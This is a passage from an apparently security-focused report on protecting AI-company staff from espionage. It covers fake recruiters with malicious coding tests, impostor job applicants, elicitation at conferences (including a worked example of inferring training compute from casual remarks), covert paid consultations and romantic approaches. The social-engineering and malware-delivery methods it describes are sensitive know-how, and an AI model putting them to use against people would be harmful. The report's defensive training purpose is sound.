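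### What concealment costs

Researchers build their careers on public credit for their work. Papers and credited work on well-known models let people who don't know them judge their ability, so someone who spends five years on anonymous projects has little to show for it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that AI companies struggle to keep top researchers even with enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. A company that also withholds researchers' names gives them another reason to leave, and those who leave take what they know with them. Secrecy can also hurt hiring, because good candidates want to know who they would be working with.

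Large physics projects suggest a compromise. The post on Computational Complexity compares OpenAI's paper to one by ATLAS, a team that confirmed the existence of the Higgs boson. That paper gives only the team's name in the usual place for authors and lists nearly three thousand individual names at the end. This gives everyone some credit without showing an attacker who matters most. Project leads lose recognition, though, and they may be the hardest employees to replace. Their employer could keep a private record of who did what and confirm it to future employers on request.

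Names also make people accountable. Publishers expect authors to take responsibility for their work and declare conflicts of interest, so the blog's author thinks that if OpenAI published the paper formally, it should list everyone who worked on the model and name at least one corresponding author. One reader dismissed the reason for omitting names as "purely deceptive marketing" before a stock market listing. The reader offered no evidence, but a company that hides names for security should expect the same suspicion. The suspicion would be most justified over safety claims. Outsiders have good reason to ask who tested a model and who decided to release it, so the company should keep those names public and give those people extra protection.

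For most other staff, an alphabetical list that leaves out roles, individual email addresses and notes on who has left seems a reasonable compromise. Most contributors lose little credit, and the officer has to work out for himself who does what.

### How much removal can achieve

Nobody can make a published paper private again. Preprint archives generally keep earlier versions after a withdrawal, catalogues have copied the author list, and strangers have copies of public code that contain old email addresses. But the information also becomes less useful over time. A five-year-old paper shows what Priya understood when she wrote it, and her hotel booking is useless to the officer once she is home. The company therefore gains more by being careful with the next model report than by trying to erase the last one.

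It is less clear how much any of this improves safety. In BIFOLD's experiment, people clicked on personalised messages more often than on generic ones, which suggests that an attacker who knows less will do worse. The experiment did not test whether removing information reduces the number of attacks, or the number that succeed. The officer might find the same fact elsewhere. He might also switch to a colleague who has posted more, which would make Priya safer but not her employer.

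A company can at least measure how hard the search has become. If an outsider needed twenty minutes to identify the training efficiency team last year and needs two days now, the officer's job takes more work. This measures his effort, not the company's safety. It is enough to justify easy changes such as separate email addresses, but it is a weak reason to take researchers' names off their papers.

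## Preparing engineers for fake recruiters and malicious coding tests

An attacker who knows what a researcher works on and when she joined her company can also send her a convincing fake job offer. North Korean hackers have approached software developers this way for years, mostly to steal cryptocurrency. The same method would work against an engineer whose laptop has access to an AI company's code.

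### From the first message to the stolen passwords

Sam, another invented character, is an infrastructure engineer who approves many of Priya's code changes. A recruiter messages him on LinkedIn about a senior job at a small AI start-up. Her profile shows a photograph, a plausible career and plenty of contacts. The job is remote and pays a third more than his current one.

Sam replies from his personal account, and they soon move to Telegram. The recruiter sends him a document about the product, the vacancy and the practical interview that comes next. Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo’s Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* describes a real document of this kind, which included a design for a supposed cryptocurrency exchange.

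After a friendly technical conversation, Sam gets his test. He has to download a small project from GitHub, fix a bug in it and return it by the next evening.

The fault is real, but the project also contains hidden instructions that download malware. Microsoft (2026) describes two ways Sam could trigger them. He may run the project, as the test requires. Or he may open it in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, which asks whether he trusts the project's author. If he clicks yes, the editor automatically runs tasks written by the attackers, which could infect his computer before he has read any of the code.

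Some attackers direct the candidate to a fake interview site instead of sending a project. The site shows a fake technical error, with instructions to fix it by copying a command and pasting it into the candidate's computer. The command installs the malware. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix.

Like SugarGh0st, the malware lets the attackers control the computer remotely. They search it for password stores, cryptographic keys, source code and the tokens that let software log in without a password. Sam notices nothing, sends in his solution and gets a rejection a week later.

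If an engineer takes a malicious coding test on a work laptop, the attackers may be able to reach the employer's code. If the engineer uses a personal computer, they may still find a work password saved in the browser. They can also wait for the engineer to change jobs. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign in which hackers kept their access to victims' computers in the hope that other technology firms would hire the victims. At least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft.

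### From Operation Dream Job to Contagious Interview

In 2020, security firms found North Korean hackers offering fake jobs to people in the defence industry, a campaign known as Operation Dream Job. In 2022, Google warned that hackers posing as recruiters from Disney, Google and Oracle had made similar approaches to 250 people at ten companies, including news media and software vendors. These attacks were still fairly close to ordinary phishing, since they relied on malicious emails and a flaw in the Chrome browser.

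Contagious Interview, a campaign that began by December 2022, moved the malware into the hiring process. Security firms have about a dozen names for the campaign or the group behind it, including WaterPlum, PurpleBravo and Famous Chollima.

On 18 September 2026, agencies from Japan, the US, Australia and Germany published a joint warning about fake recruiters and malicious coding tests. *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) reports that Japan's police and the FBI believe the hackers work under North Korea's Munitions Industry Department.

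The security firm Expel follows what it suspects is an offshoot of a larger North Korean organisation. Hutchins (2026), in *Inside Lazarus*, suggests that its members may have started out as fraudulent IT workers before turning to malware. SC Media summarises Expel's figures, which appear here beside the other main counts:

| Who counted | Period | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | August 2024 to September 2025 | 3,136 internet addresses linked to likely targets; 20 organisations that may have been victims |
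| Expel, via SC Media | January to March 2026 | 2,726 compromised systems; up to $12 million stolen |
| Four governments, via Greig and gHale | December 2025 to July 2026 | At least 30,000 infected devices in more than 100 countries; money or login details taken from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets; $10.71 million sent to North Korea |

These counts probably overlap, so they can't be added together. Expel's monetary figure for three months is higher than the governments' figure for eight, possibly because Expel gives an upper limit while the governments give the amount transferred to North Korea. None of the figures shows how many victims had access to an employer's secrets.

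The attackers changed their methods several times in 2026. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Jamf had found a significant new version of the attack through Visual Studio Code. In March, Trend Micro identified more than 750 infected code repositories, including some that belonged to organisations such as the database company DataStax. A colleague's project can therefore infect an engineer's computer even if the engineer has never talked to a recruiter.

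*North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June on another group, probably also North Korean, that was sending developers fake tasks. More recently, Elastic Security Labs found the malware hidden inside image files. The attackers had posted the fake job in a Slack workspace that Elastic, a software company, runs for its users.

A course for engineers should concentrate on the request to open or run a stranger's project, because that request has hardly changed. A course that teaches them to look for particular files will soon be out of date.

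### How much of this has reached AI staff

AI companies appear in these reports mostly as bait. According to the joint warning quoted in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026), the attackers often impersonate real AI companies and have also used recruiting services. This makes sense, since many developers would like a job in AI.

There is less evidence that AI staff have been victims. Recorded Future includes AI among the industries of its 20 possible victim organisations. It doesn't name the organisations, which were based in ten countries, including India, Italy and Vietnam but not the US. None of these accounts names a machine-learning engineer or a leading AI company as a victim. The closest known case is the attack on the Axios maintainer, which used a similar method and reached OpenAI through his software.

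So far, the attackers have mainly sought money, and they prefer to target people who work with cryptocurrency. But malware that collects wallet passwords will also collect an AI company's login details, and a thief who finds them can pass them on. The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) reports the governments' warning that infections create opportunities for espionage and theft of intellectual property. This is enough reason to train every engineer, though it doesn't show that North Korea is using fake interviews to hunt for model weights.

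### Why ordinary training doesn't prepare engineers

Awareness courses usually tell people to distrust unexpected attachments and strange links. But Sam has been expecting this test for days, it comes from someone he has spoken to, and the link leads to the real GitHub. Engineers like Sam also download and run unfamiliar code all the time, and one who refused to would get little done.

Sam also has nobody at work to ask. He could show a colleague a strange invoice, but he doesn't want his colleagues to know that he is looking for another job. He is keen to do well and has a deadline, and Microsoft notes that this combination lowers people's resistance.

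An employer can't see much of a fake recruiter's contact with an engineer. The messages go to the engineer's personal accounts, so the company's filters never check them. If the engineer takes the coding test at home, the company's security software isn't there to detect the malware. Simulated phishing sent to work addresses won't show how the engineer would respond to a fake recruiter.

Engineers at AI companies hear from recruiters constantly, and some will take interviews whatever their managers think. The trainer should admit this at the start, because teaching engineers to interview safely with competitors may feel odd, and some managers will see it as encouragement to leave. The trainer can also point out that the thieves will probably take the engineer's own savings and identity documents first, which gives engineers a selfish reason to listen.

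### Four habits to teach

**Engineers should check a recruiter independently before opening any file.** As they would with someone claiming to be an official, they should find the hiring company's website themselves and use the contact details there to ask whether the recruiter works for the company and whether the vacancy exists. If the recruiter works for an agency, they should ask whether the company has hired that agency.

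This works well against someone impersonating a real company, but not when the company itself is fake. Recorded Future found that the attackers invent organisations with their own websites, and whoever answers the telephone there will confirm the recruiter's identity. It separately identified at least seven suspected North Korean front companies that imitated real IT firms. Looking for warnings about a website isn't conclusive either. SentinelOne's *Contagious Interview* describes how the attackers check security databases to see whether anyone has flagged their sites. A small start-up with a short history may be genuine, but the engineer can't confirm that with these checks, so they should treat its test as unsafe and go on to the next precaution.

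**Engineers should run coding tests only on a disposable machine, never on a work laptop.** The simplest choice is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and can be deleted afterwards. It should contain no passwords, keys or personal files, share no folders with the real computer, and have no accounts signed in. A rented cloud machine is safer, because the code never touches the engineer's own computer. Engineers should also open the project only on the disposable machine, since opening it in Visual Studio Code can be enough to start an infection.

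The company can't easily supply the machine, because few people would use their employer's equipment to apply elsewhere. But it can give every engineer a one-page guide to setting one up with a personal account, and let them practise on a harmless project during the course.

Running the code in a disposable virtual machine limits what malware can steal, but it doesn't reliably show whether the code is safe. One version of the malware could recognise virtual machines made with four common products, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attackers' servers can also check a victim's location and computer and withhold the malware depending on the result, according to *Contagious Interview* (2025), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of hacking groups. An engineer who sees nothing bad happen in the virtual machine therefore can't assume the project is safe to run on his real one.

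The attackers may also try to talk the engineer out of using a disposable machine. MITRE records that they have persuaded victims to switch off Docker, a tool that keeps a program partly separated from the rest of the computer, and run the code directly. An honest employer has little reason to object to this precaution, so the engineer should end the interview if asked to drop it. But the disposable machine can't protect anything he types into it. If he signs in to his usual GitHub account there to submit his answer, the attackers can steal that login.

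**Engineers should refuse to run commands meant to fix technical problems in an interview.** If a camera or microphone fails, they should leave the call and suggest another service they already use. They should not paste in a command, install an "update" or give the interviewer control of their computer.

The rule has to be this narrow because engineers copy commands from instruction pages every day and would ignore a course that told them never to do so. But it won't stop them from running a malicious command in the project's ordinary setup instructions or accepting the prompt to trust the author. The disposable machine is meant for those cases.

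**Engineers should report a mistake at once, even if it reveals a job search.** The FBI (2024) recommends disconnecting the affected computer from the internet immediately but leaving it on, because turning it off may destroy traces of the malware. The engineer should then use another device to call the security team, who can cancel the engineer's logins, replace any keys that were on the computer, and check whether someone has used the engineer's account to change code.

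Sam will only make that call if he believes he won't lose his job or his next promotion over it. The company should promise that it won't penalize employees for reporting, and that the security team won't tell Sam's manager about the interview. It should also accept reports about personal computers.

Reporting an attack can't undo the theft of data already copied. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) explains that attackers break in, run the malware and steal passwords in a single interaction, so even a quick report may come too late to protect some passwords. Victims who notice nothing won't report the attack at all, so engineers should also report tests that merely seemed odd. LMG Security's *The Job Interview Is the Attack* (2026) describes how one of the firm's testers uncovered a campaign because a contact had forwarded him a suspicious interview project.

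The company should ask new hires the same question. Some may have taken a dozen coding tests while job hunting, on the same computer they now want to use for work email. Giving them a new laptop and keeping the old one away from company accounts would block attackers who wait for a victim to change jobs.

An AI company should also look at how it recruits. If its recruiters write from personal accounts and send candidates projects to run, it is teaching people to accept what attackers do. The company can invite candidates to verify recruiters through the same public address that policy contacts use, and offer tests that don't require running its code. These measures help candidates more than current staff, but some of those candidates will soon join the company.

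Three of the four habits do little against a recruiter who wants information and sends no malware. In June 2026, the security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese military intelligence was using job sites in this way. According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, there were thousands of such job adverts. Wired-Gov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) adds that the officers represent fake companies outside China, so a telephone call to the company might confirm the recruiter's whole story. Engineers can protect themselves by saying nothing about unpublished work in an interview, and by being just as careful when offered a paid "consultation" instead of a job.

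### When the applicant is the impostor

North Koreans also apply for jobs under false names. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in its share-offering filing, says it has already faced false applicants and expects more. The filing does not identify the applicants or their sponsors, but the North Korean scheme is the best-documented example.

Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* found 22 fake identities used to apply to more than 1,100 companies, with operators sometimes sending 60 or more applications a day. Amazon has blocked over 1,800 applications that it believed came from North Koreans, according to Information Age's *Considering that great-sounding new dev job you saw online*.

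Many of these workers want the salary and do the job they were hired for, but others do more harm. Greig reports that one extorted a company over payment and published its source code. Information Age recounts that the security firm KnowBe4 sent a new employee a laptop, which began launching malware attacks within moments of arriving.

Interviewers should learn how to spot fake applicants. The FBI (2025) suggests asking applicants for specific details about where they live or studied, and doing as much of the hiring as possible in person. TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000 devices* lists other warning signs, such as an impressive résumé followed by a weak interview, repeated technical trouble on video calls, and a refusal to meet. Some applicants use software to swap their faces on video, so a video call is weaker proof of identity than it used to be.

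Many honest candidates also show these signs because they are nervous or their cameras break. The FBI notes that North Korean applicants often claim to have studied outside the US, but many of the best AI researchers did study abroad. If interviewers apply the checks only to people with foreign names or degrees, they will insult good candidates and miss an impostor who has stolen an American identity. Every finalist should face the same checks, including an in-person meeting before the company grants access to any code.

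The company then must check that the person it interviewed is the one who starts work. According to another FBI notice (2025), helpers in the US receive company laptops for fake workers and connect them so that the workers seem to be in the country. Handing over the laptop in person, to someone whose face matches the identity document and the interview, makes this scheme harder to carry out.

Some impostors will still get hired. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes three cases that the security firm Huntress investigated after the companies had hired the suspects. In one, investigators noticed that three employees of an Australian healthcare company kept hiding their locations, and that two had suspiciously similar passports. In another, a financial firm's laptop had a device attached that let someone control it remotely. So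 IT staff and managers need to know these signs too.

If a company finds that it has hired an impostor, it should assume that every password, system and document he could reach is exposed. Limiting new employees' access in their first months reduces that exposure. It also gives some protection against an applicant who has agreed to work for someone else but passes every identity check because he is using his real name.

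## Preparing staff for elicitation at conferences and social events

The habits that protect an engineer from a malicious coding test don't help when the attacker only wants to talk. Priya didn't open a file or type a password at dinner in Vienna, but she still told Tomas something her employer wanted to keep secret.

A US defence training guide, CDSE's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), lists conferences and elicitation among the methods that together account for over 80% of targeting cases. The figure doesn't show how often anyone tries elicitation on AI researchers, because it combines all of those methods and the guide is for the defence sector.

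### Why it works on researchers

Elicitation relies on good manners and, with researchers, on professional habits. SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a sheet for American academics, warns about subtle questions, professional requests, flattery and attempts to exploit their expertise. Counterintelligence trainers also teach more specific techniques.

Flattery gets an expert talking about her own work. If Tomas tells Priya that her old paper was years ahead of its time, she will probably want to explain how her thinking has changed, but all her work since then is confidential.

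An elicitor may make a deliberate error so that a researcher will correct it. Researchers routinely correct mistakes in reviews and seminars, and letting one pass can feel almost dishonest. The correction may also be more precise than the answer to a direct question, because a direct question would have put the researcher on guard.

When someone shares a confidence, people feel rude if they offer nothing in return. Academics often swap unpublished results, and someone who only listens soon gets a bad reputation. An elicitor can exploit this by sharing gossip about a rival laboratory, which doesn't have to be true to prompt a confidence in return.

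An elicitor can also pretend to know a secret already. The employee may then see little harm in discussing it, and if she doesn't object to what the elicitor says, he can take that as confirmation.

Finally, an elicitor can narrow down a number by suggesting a figure that is too high and then one that is too low. Replying "less than that" hardly feels like a disclosure, and researchers enjoy estimating things.

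### The dinner, continued

Suppose Priya had been more careful in Vienna. When Tomas claimed that nobody could train a model so cheaply without buying better data, she replied only that her company hadn't bought any. He still wants to know the method, and also how much computing power the model took.

He complains that his university's last experiment ran for five months. Priya sympathises and says her team's main run took only seven weeks. He says he has heard that it used a hundred thousand chips. She laughs and says it wasn't even thirty thousand. He guesses ten thousand, and she tells him it was more than double that.

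Tomas moves on to his university's computers, which waste half their capacity. Priya says her team's are worse and use only about 40% of theirs. Over coffee, he mentions a student who has run out of good text to train a model on. Priya says the same thing happened to her team about halfway through.

Her company has already announced which chip it uses, and the manufacturer publishes its top speed, say 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Seven weeks is about 4.2 million seconds. Back at his hotel, Tomas takes the middle of his range for the number of chips and multiplies:

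25,000 chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 4.2 million seconds ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The run took about 29 million chip-hours, give or take 20% because the number of chips is uncertain. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the run cost roughly $88 million. Tomas can also work out part of the method. The company ran out of good text halfway through and didn't buy more, so it probably reused old text or generated its own.

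Priya could have stopped him at any of these points:

| What Tomas did | What he learned | A reply that would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Complained about a five-month experiment | The run took seven weeks | "Five months sounds miserable. What went wrong?" |
| Guessed too high, then too low | Between 20,000 and 30,000 chips | "I don't discuss numbers", to both guesses |
| Assumed that her computers had the same problem | They run at about 40% of top speed | "There are some good papers on that. Which have you read?" |
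| Asked for sympathy about a student | Good text ran out halfway | "What has she tried so far?" |

She didn't have to catch every attempt, because the estimate is a product of several numbers. If she had refused to discuss the chips and answered everything else, Tomas would still have been left with a very wide range for the total. This is worth telling staff, because someone who realises halfway through dinner that she has said too much may think it pointless to stop.

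Priya's refusals also have to be consistent. If she laughs at wrong guesses and says "I can't discuss that" to the right one, she has confirmed that guess.

### Agreeing what to discuss, and practising

Priya shouldn't have to decide over dessert whether the length of a training run is secret. She and her manager can sort likely topics into three groups before she travels:

| Group | Examples for Priya |
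|---|---|
| Open | Her published papers, the public model report, her opinions of other people's published work |
| Limited | A joint project, with the partners working on it; a draft paper, once her manager has agreed |
| Closed | Chip numbers, length and cost of training runs, sources of data, failed experiments, colleagues' projects and travel |

The list should be short enough to remember and general enough to reveal nothing if she loses it. If a topic isn't on it, she should avoid it until she can ask.

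CPNI's *Countries and Conferences*, British guidance for academics, suggests assessing the risks before travel based on the country and the reason for the visit. For a conference close to home, a fifteen-minute talk with a manager may be enough. A trip to a country whose government wants the company's technology needs a longer talk, which should also cover the devices the employee takes.

The FBI (2011) recommends several ways for travellers to deflect questions: preparing talking points, answering a question with a question, asking "Why?", changing the subject, sticking to old public information, and leaving the conversation. These suit researchers well because counter-questions are normal in technical discussions and most people like talking about their own work.

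Some of the FBI's other suggestions suit them less. Priya can't convincingly pretend not to know the subject she is famous for. A hypothetical answer is risky too, since an expert who makes up a plausible number may well choose one close to the truth. The FBI also advises against talking alone. A colleague at the table could have changed the subject for Priya if he had seen the same list, but if he hadn't, he might have corrected her figures.

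Staff should practise these replies aloud, in pairs. One person plays the stranger and gets a card naming an invented secret to find out. The other knows all the details of the invented project but not which one is on the card. After ten minutes, the stranger explains what they have worked out and from which remarks. This last step matters most, because people seldom notice what their answers reveal when combined.

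AI companies increasingly employ people who could run such exercises. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites workforce data from Revelio Labs showing that between the start of 2026 and mid-November, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions and OpenAI hired 22.

Staff should rehearse shortly before the event. *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cites a finding that information campaigns against telephone-based social engineering still work after one week but are useless after two. The finding may not fully apply here, because a telephone call is different from a friendly dinner and staff may remember a rehearsal longer than an information campaign. Still, a yearly course looks like poor preparation for a conference ten months later, and a short refresher in the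 week before departure takes little time.

Afterwards, the company should talk to everyone who went, ideally within a few days. In *What Is the CCTS Method of Contact?*, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which advises defence contractors, lists a useful warning sign: one person asks different employees at a stand for the same information. Each employee may remember only a pleasant chat, so the pattern appears only when someone compares their accounts. The debrief should cover who asked about closed topics, what staff replied, and who wants to stay in touch. Priya must be able to admit, without getting into trouble, that she mentioned the seven weeks, or the company won't learn what Tomas knows.

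### Most curious strangers are honest

Many researchers will object to this because they go to conferences to exchange ideas, and nearly everyone who asks them a probing question is simply interested. US counterintelligence officials partly agree. NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025) names elicitation as a way of acquiring research, but also calls for a balance between openness and security.

Researchers are right that most strangers who ask about confidential work aren't spies. Suppose a researcher meets a thousand strangers over several years, and two are collecting information for a government. Both ask about confidential work, but so do a fifth of the honest strangers, because it's interesting. Of the roughly 200 people who ask, only about 1% are spies. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic numbers, a researcher who treats every probing question as an attack will nearly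 always be wrong.

Getting to know someone may not help much with spotting their lies either. CREST cites evidence that earlier contact with a person makes it easier to recognise when they are telling the truth, but not necessarily when they are lying. Two months of friendly emails may have made Priya more confident about Tomas without making her any better at recognising when he is lying.

So the rule should depend on the topic rather than the person. Priya can be as warm and curious as she likes with everyone, as long as she tells nobody the chip numbers. She then doesn't have to judge strangers by their accent or employer. The rule also prevents leaks through honest people, since a friend at a rival laboratory who hears about the seven weeks can use the information or repeat it.

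The rule still has a drawback, because staff who share less will probably hear less, and their company then learns less from conferences. The company can best limit this by keeping the closed list short and giving staff something good to talk about, such as a recent paper or an unsolved problem that it is happy to discuss. If researchers come back saying they had to deflect half their conversations, the list is too long.

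A stranger's behaviour matters more after Priya deflects a question, because an honest researcher usually moves on, while a collector has a reason to return to the subject. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, also warns about relationships that move unusually fast, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, similarly asked politicians to make a note of strange encounters, such as with someone who keeps suggesting a private meeting, and to be wary of "overt flattery". Any one of these signs can be innocent, but a combination is worth mentioning to the security team.

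O'Neill was talking about executives, who may refuse to listen once they trust someone. Executives should do the same rehearsals as everyone else. Their assistants and colleagues need someone to turn to if they are worried about an executive's new friend.

### When the stranger offers to pay

Businesses commonly pay for expertise. Expert networks arrange paid calls between investors and people who know an industry, and AI companies buy knowledge in a similar way. Zeff (2025) reports in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, connects AI laboratories with former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms. An AI researcher may therefore see nothing odd in an offer to pay for an hour of her time. Even when the firm making the offer is honest, she may not know who its client is.

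OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small network of accounts that used ChatGPT to translate messages offering such payments. The users wrote to the chatbot in Chinese, mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. They posed as staff of two news outlets and a consultancy, Visionary Advisory Group, which was supposedly based in Turkey. Some messages offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic and financial policy, and others offered to pay for classified documents. The users also contacted journalists and researchers publicly on X. They themselves described the organisations as fronts for intelligence work. OpenAI banned the accounts but had too little evidence to judge whether anyone had accepted the money.

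Other schemes started with job adverts. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the websites of 13 fake consultancies, the earliest dating from November 2023. The people behind the consultancies used AI-generated photographs and stolen identities, and had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the work seem legitimate. They advertised on several job sites, including Wellfound, which caters to start-ups. US officials suspect that Chinese intelligence was involved, but the people running the consultancies have denied that any foreign government was.

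The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, part of the five-country warning about fake recruiters, explains how the work becomes espionage. The recruit first writes a trial report on a general subject such as international trade. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information for the next report, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Each report earns the recruit a few hundred to several thousand dollars, often paid from a stranger's account. The first report may contain no secrets, so there is no obvious moment to refuse.

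The method is about a decade old and continued after the seizures. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) notes that the Singaporean Dickson Yeo similarly used front companies on LinkedIn to recruit sources. In July 2026 it described websites that fitted the pattern, though it could not firmly link them to Chinese intelligence. It also mentions a purported Singaporean consultant who reportedly offered $10,000 to a staff member of a US congressional committee on China.

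Nearly all of these approaches were aimed at officials, soldiers and policy experts. At an AI company, the policy staff most closely resemble these targets. There is less reason to think that engineers get the same offers, but US defence officials see a shift towards targeting technology. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) describes a DCSA warning from early 2026 that foreign intelligence services increasingly approach defence contractors' staff through recruiting and professional outreach.

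A client can also hide behind research funding. The Hacker News' *MI5 Says China’s MSS Funded Research Involving 100+ U.K.-Linked Academics* (2026) reports MI5's warning that the China General Technology Research Institute pays for research on AI and other subjects. MI5 considers the institute a front for China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics with links to the UK have contributed to its projects, some perhaps without knowing where the money came from. China's embassy called the accusations fabricated. An AI researcher who still advises students, as Priya does, could unknowingly join such a project through an old colleague who also doesn't know who funds it.

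A company should require approval for any paid interview, consulting, talk or outside research. The employee should find out who the final client is, who will pay, and what the client wants to know. If nobody will identify the client, she should decline. A sponsored talk also needs a list of topics that covers the questions, the dinner and any private meeting afterwards. DCSA's *BTAC Bulletin* (2025) notes that a genuine employer respects limits on sensitive information, so a request for "insider" material is reason enough to end the arrangement.

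Approval has to be quick, and the company should often say yes, or staff will accept small fees without asking. Tomas needs an undeclared fee, because he can't threaten to expose a payment that Priya's employer already knows about.

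## Preparing staff for romantic and sexual approaches

An employer can reasonably ask Priya to declare a consulting fee, but asking her to declare whom she is sleeping with is far more intrusive and would require strong evidence to justify. Honeypots are also the topic staff are most likely to laugh at.

### Three ways it can work

Attackers use romance and sex in three main ways, and the target has a different chance to stop each one:

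| Approach | What the attacker needs from the target | Where the target can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Long relationship that yields information | Trust, time together and a habit of talking about work | When the partner first asks for something confidential, or for access |
| Brief encounter used for blackmail | Something the target is afraid to reveal, and nobody safe to tell | When the threat arrives, before doing the first favour |
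| Online romance that leads to malware or money | Private contact with someone the target has never met | When the partner sends a file or suggests an investment |

East Germany's Stasi used long relationships systematically. Tatlow and Feng's *How Honey Traps Work in China* describes its "Romeo" operation, which ensnared scores of lonely German women. One target, Gabriele Gast, was a West German doctoral student when she took a research trip to East Germany in 1968 and fell in love with a Stasi man. She joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service in 1973, became a senior analyst, and passed secrets to the Stasi until her arrest in 1990.

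The Stasi approached Gast years before she had access to valuable secrets. A patient intelligence service could do the same with a promising machine-learning student, so a course that warns only about strangers in hotel bars would miss the most damaging kind of relationship, one that began before the employee joined the company.

In the 1950s, the KGB blackmailed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with what *The spy who loved me?* (2026) calls "intimate photos revealing his homosexuality". Sex between men was then a crime in Britain, so Vassall would have risked prison as well as his job by telling his employer. The KGB also paid him, which gave it a second hold over him. He spied for the Soviet Union until British police arrested him in 1962, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

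In an online romance, the attacker never has to meet the target. In 2021 Proofpoint described a Facebook profile for "Marcella Flores", supposedly an aerobics instructor in Liverpool, and linked it to Iranian hackers. "Marcella" corresponded for months with an employee of an aerospace contractor's subsidiary, then sent a malicious file disguised as a diet survey. Criminals are similarly patient in talking people into fake investments. Employers should worry about this too, because an employee who has just lost their savings is easier to bribe.

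Some online partners ask for secrets directly. David Slater, a civilian employee of the US Air Force, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to pass on classified information through a dating site. His correspondent, who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine, had asked what the screens in the "special room" showed.

### The evidence on technology workers

In October 2025, The Times of London reported that Chinese and Russian agents were using seduction to obtain Silicon Valley's secrets. One of its main sources was James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, which advises companies on risks from China. He said he was receiving a great many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women, and that two women had tried to get into a conference on the risks of Chinese investment. An unnamed former counterintelligence official described a Russian woman who had married an American aerospace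 engineer.

Mulvenon knows the subject well, but his examples are weak evidence. The LinkedIn requests could have come from ordinary fraudsters, and many people have innocent reasons to attend a conference on Chinese investment. Neither example involves a technology worker who gave secrets to a lover.

A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's training covers honeypots. OpenAI evidently thinks the threat is plausible enough to mention. The onvista summary gives no example of an employee who encountered one.

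The most prominent recent case is the "Nvidia affair", which Constantin lists with the Palantir and OpenAI cases in the summary of the Financial Times' November 2026 investigation. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips many AI companies use to train their models, had an affair with Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer. According to AsiaOne's *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the New York Times reported that US intelligence had determined she was gathering information for Beijing. China called the allegation a smear. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that he resigned in November, but the board unanimously reinstated him on the 23rd, a day after President Trump called for his return.

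US officials agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters story, says she had contact with people associated with China's Ministry of State Security. The FBI assessed that the intelligence did not show that she was a Chinese intelligence officer or asset. The CIA saw no clear sign that she had sensitive national security information or was passing it to China, but did not rule out new evidence. But a classified memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset.

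On 5 December, CIA director John Ratcliffe "broadly confirmed" Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). Having ties to an agency is different from seducing someone on its orders, and officials reportedly told congressional staff that they had no evidence of such orders, according to Kanchwala's *Love, Not Spying?*. The Justice Department is investigating her for possible foreign agent violations, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reports. Jensen Huang told Congress that he never gave her confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

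The case therefore isn't a proven example of a honeypot, but it is still useful for training because several of its lessons don't depend on whether she was a spy. She worked for a major customer. Tatlow and Feng relay reports that she asked him for a job in Nvidia's government affairs team as late as May 2026, which she did not get. He also admitted leaving her alone with his phone and laptop (Davis, 2026, *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal*). An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would require an executive to declare a relationship with a customer's executive.

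### How far the old cases apply

When the KGB trapped someone in Moscow, it could choose the flat, hide the camera and control the witnesses. A foreign service would find this much harder in San Francisco. People there are also far less likely to lose a job for being gay than they were in Vassall's Britain, though exposure could still endanger an employee with family in a country that punishes homosexuality.

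Attackers also have easier options than romance. A government that wants a training method can offer the researcher a well-paid job, which is quicker and may be legal.

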